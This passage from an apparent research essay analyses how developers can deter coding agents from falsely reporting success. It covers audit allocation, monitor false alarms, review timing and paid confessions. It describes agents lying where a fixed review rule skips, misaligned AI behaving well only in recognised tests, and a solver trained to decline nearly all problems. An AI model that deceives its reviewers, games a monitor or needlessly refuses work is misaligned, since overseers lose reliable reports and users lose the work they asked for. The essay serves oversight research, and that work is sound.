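These agents reported on unsafe tasks in games with a single decision, so the numbers do not transfer to false reports on long coding tasks. The reason concentrating audits worked is more useful here: honesty in one group reduced what the others gained from silence. In coding tasks, once an agent reports one kind of repair honestly, the reviews spent on it can likewise move to the next kind. If success in one place neither reduces the gain from lying elsewhere nor frees reviews, concentrating audits only leaves the other places unaudited.

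### How deeply to look, and at which steps

A developer can also save reviewer time by using quicker reviews on some runs. Suppose a fifth of the lies on long tasks are crude, and a one-hour skim catches only those. An eight-hour review catches all the crude lies and 75% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. Skimming two-thirds of the runs and fully reviewing the rest gives an average p of 40% for 3.3 hours per run. Reaching the same average with full reviews alone would mean reviewing half the runs, which takes 4 hours per run.

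The saving is misleading because p is only 25% for the subtle lies, and training would favour them. Raising p for the subtle lies to 40% requires full reviews of 53% of the runs. Those reviews also catch 53% of the crude lies, which is already above 40%, so the skims are unnecessary.

Quick checks are more useful for choosing which reports to review in full, provided they do not raise too many false alarms. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to flag violations by companies. In their model, partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When human review is scarce, the monitor's false positive rate matters as much as its detection rate.

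The same thing can happen in training. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports contain lies, and reviewers have time to read 50, which they choose at random from those a monitor flags.

| Lies flagged | Honest reports flagged | Total flags | Lies that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 125 | 24% |
| 80% | 20% | 230 | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 78 | 39% |

The more sensitive monitor sends fewer lies to reviewers, because its false alarms crowd them out.

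Reviewers can also save time by reading only the steps that bear on a claim. For the import bug, these might be the last test with a dropped connection, any edits to the tests, and the final report, but someone still has to find them among 240 steps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models could do this in software projects. In one test, each model read part of a real conversation between a user and a coding agent. It had to find the decision that the user later objected to, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep, along with the evidence for it. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures.

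Sun and colleagues improved most scores by reorganising the record before the model read it. They used ordinary software to group each request with the actions and responses that followed, and kept links to the original text. This takes little compute, but judging by the scores, a reviewer who reads only the steps a model selects will often miss the important one. With a fixed selection rule, training could also teach the agent to lie in the steps the rule skips. Adding a few random steps to each review would give every part of the record some chance of being checked.

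### Timing and unpredictability

Late penalties are less effective than early ones, so the order in which reviewers work matters. Suppose a monitor flags 50 reports a day and reviewers can handle 40. If they always start with the oldest, the queue reaches 100 reports after ten days, and each new report waits two and a half days. With one update every 1.6 hours, the penalty arrives about 37 updates late. If reviewers instead take a random 40 of each day's 50 reports, they review the same number, but penalties arrive within a day. The developer can hold back the flagged reports until the day's reviews are finished and exclude the ten unreviewed ones from training.

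Choosing reports at random also makes the checks unpredictable. Agarwal and colleagues propose making the random choice only after the solver has finished its answer, so the answer cannot depend on whether it will be checked. This works better than trying to keep a schedule secret, because the solver has no schedule to infer. The solver may still learn which lies the judge tends to miss.

Unpredictability matters most for a model that reasons about tests. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) consider a developer who cannot punish a possibly misaligned AI and can only test it and decide whether to deploy it. If the AI can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test and pursues its own goals once deployed, so the developer learns nothing from the tests. If it cannot tell them apart and remembers no earlier tests, it has to behave well with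 the same probability in every test and in real use.

For example, suppose a misaligned AI gains 3 from behaving badly in real use, loses 1 from behaving well there, and gets 0 if the developer does not deploy it. The developer deploys it only if it passes every test. With one test, its best plan is to behave well 37.5% of the time. With nine tests, this rises to 67.5%, but its chance of passing all nine is about 3%. More tests therefore improve its behaviour and make it easier to identify.

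The developer can get a similar effect from an AI with a full memory by varying the number of tests at random, but only by committing to the plan in advance. The plan sometimes requires the developer to deploy the AI without knowing whether it is safe, and otherwise the developer would be tempted to back out then. The method works less well on models that recognise tests. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests can still identify a misaligned AI that gets imperfect clues about whether it is being tested, but they do not cover an AI that always knows.

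Keeping tests hidden can also stop developers from tailoring their models to the tests. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes randomised private benchmarks for this reason.

All these methods require an overseer who can judge the work once they inspect it. A commenter on *alignment as equilibrium design*, an essay about the solver and auditor, objected that developers also want good behaviour where nobody can check it. Incentives cannot directly produce good behaviour there, so it depends on whether honesty learned on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones.

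### Paying for admitted failure

A developer who cannot add more reviews can make lying less attractive by raising the reward for admitting failure. If an admitted failure receives a reward of a = 0.5 instead of 0, both break-even detection probabilities halve. At S = 1, the break-even p falls from 50% to 25% for hiding a failure and from 40% to 20% for cheating on the long tasks. The review time needed to deter hidden failures falls from 5 hours to 2.5 per long run, and from 0.53 hours to 0.26 per short run.

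OpenAI has trained models to confess. As Casheekar and Tangirala describe the method, an honest confession earns its own reward without changing the reward for the main answer. In the import example, a model could falsely report success, keep the reward for that report, and earn more by then confessing that records still go missing. Although the incentive to lie in the report remains, the confession gives the developer a reason to investigate.

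Keeping the reward for a confession separate from the reward for the original attempt is essential. Suppose a confession earns 0.3 and the developer uses it to take back the reward of 1 for the false report. A model that confesses then gets 0.3, while one that stays silent averages 1 − p(1 + S). At S = 1, silence earns more on average unless p is at least 35%. The confession is now an ordinary admission with a = 0.3, so the developer needs nearly as many audits as before. Developers can still use confessions to measure how common lying is or to improve their monitors, as long as they do not reduce the reward for the attempt that produced them.

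Rewarding admissions of failure may lead a model to give up too early. An honest attempt earns h + (1 − h)a on average, which is h(1 − a) more than giving up at once. On the long tasks, with h = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the difference is only 0.1. If the trainer deducts more than 0.1 for the time or steps an attempt takes, the model earns more reward by giving up than by trying.

Agarwal and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining to answer. By the end of training, it declined 97.5% of the problems in their main test and solved 1.5%. It also declined all 400 contest problems. When declining brought no reward, the solver trained without an auditor did not collapse this way, but it submitted about as much wrong code at the end of training as at the start.

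A reward of 0.1 for declining seems too small to cause this if the solver could expect more from trying on many of the problems. The training method, GRPO, may explain part of it. If seven of eight responses to a hard problem fail and the other declines, GRPO gives declining an advantage of about +2.6, whether it earned 0.1 or 0.9. Training on hard problems can therefore strongly reinforce declining, and because the solver uses the same weights for every problem, it may also start declining problems it could have solved.

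A developer could reward a model for admitting failure only if the record shows a serious attempt, but someone then has to check the attempt. The reward could also be larger on tasks where other attempts usually fail. Those are the long tasks, where reviews take longest and the reward saves the most time. But a model also gains least from trying on these tasks, so rewarding admitted failure there is most likely to make it fail more often.
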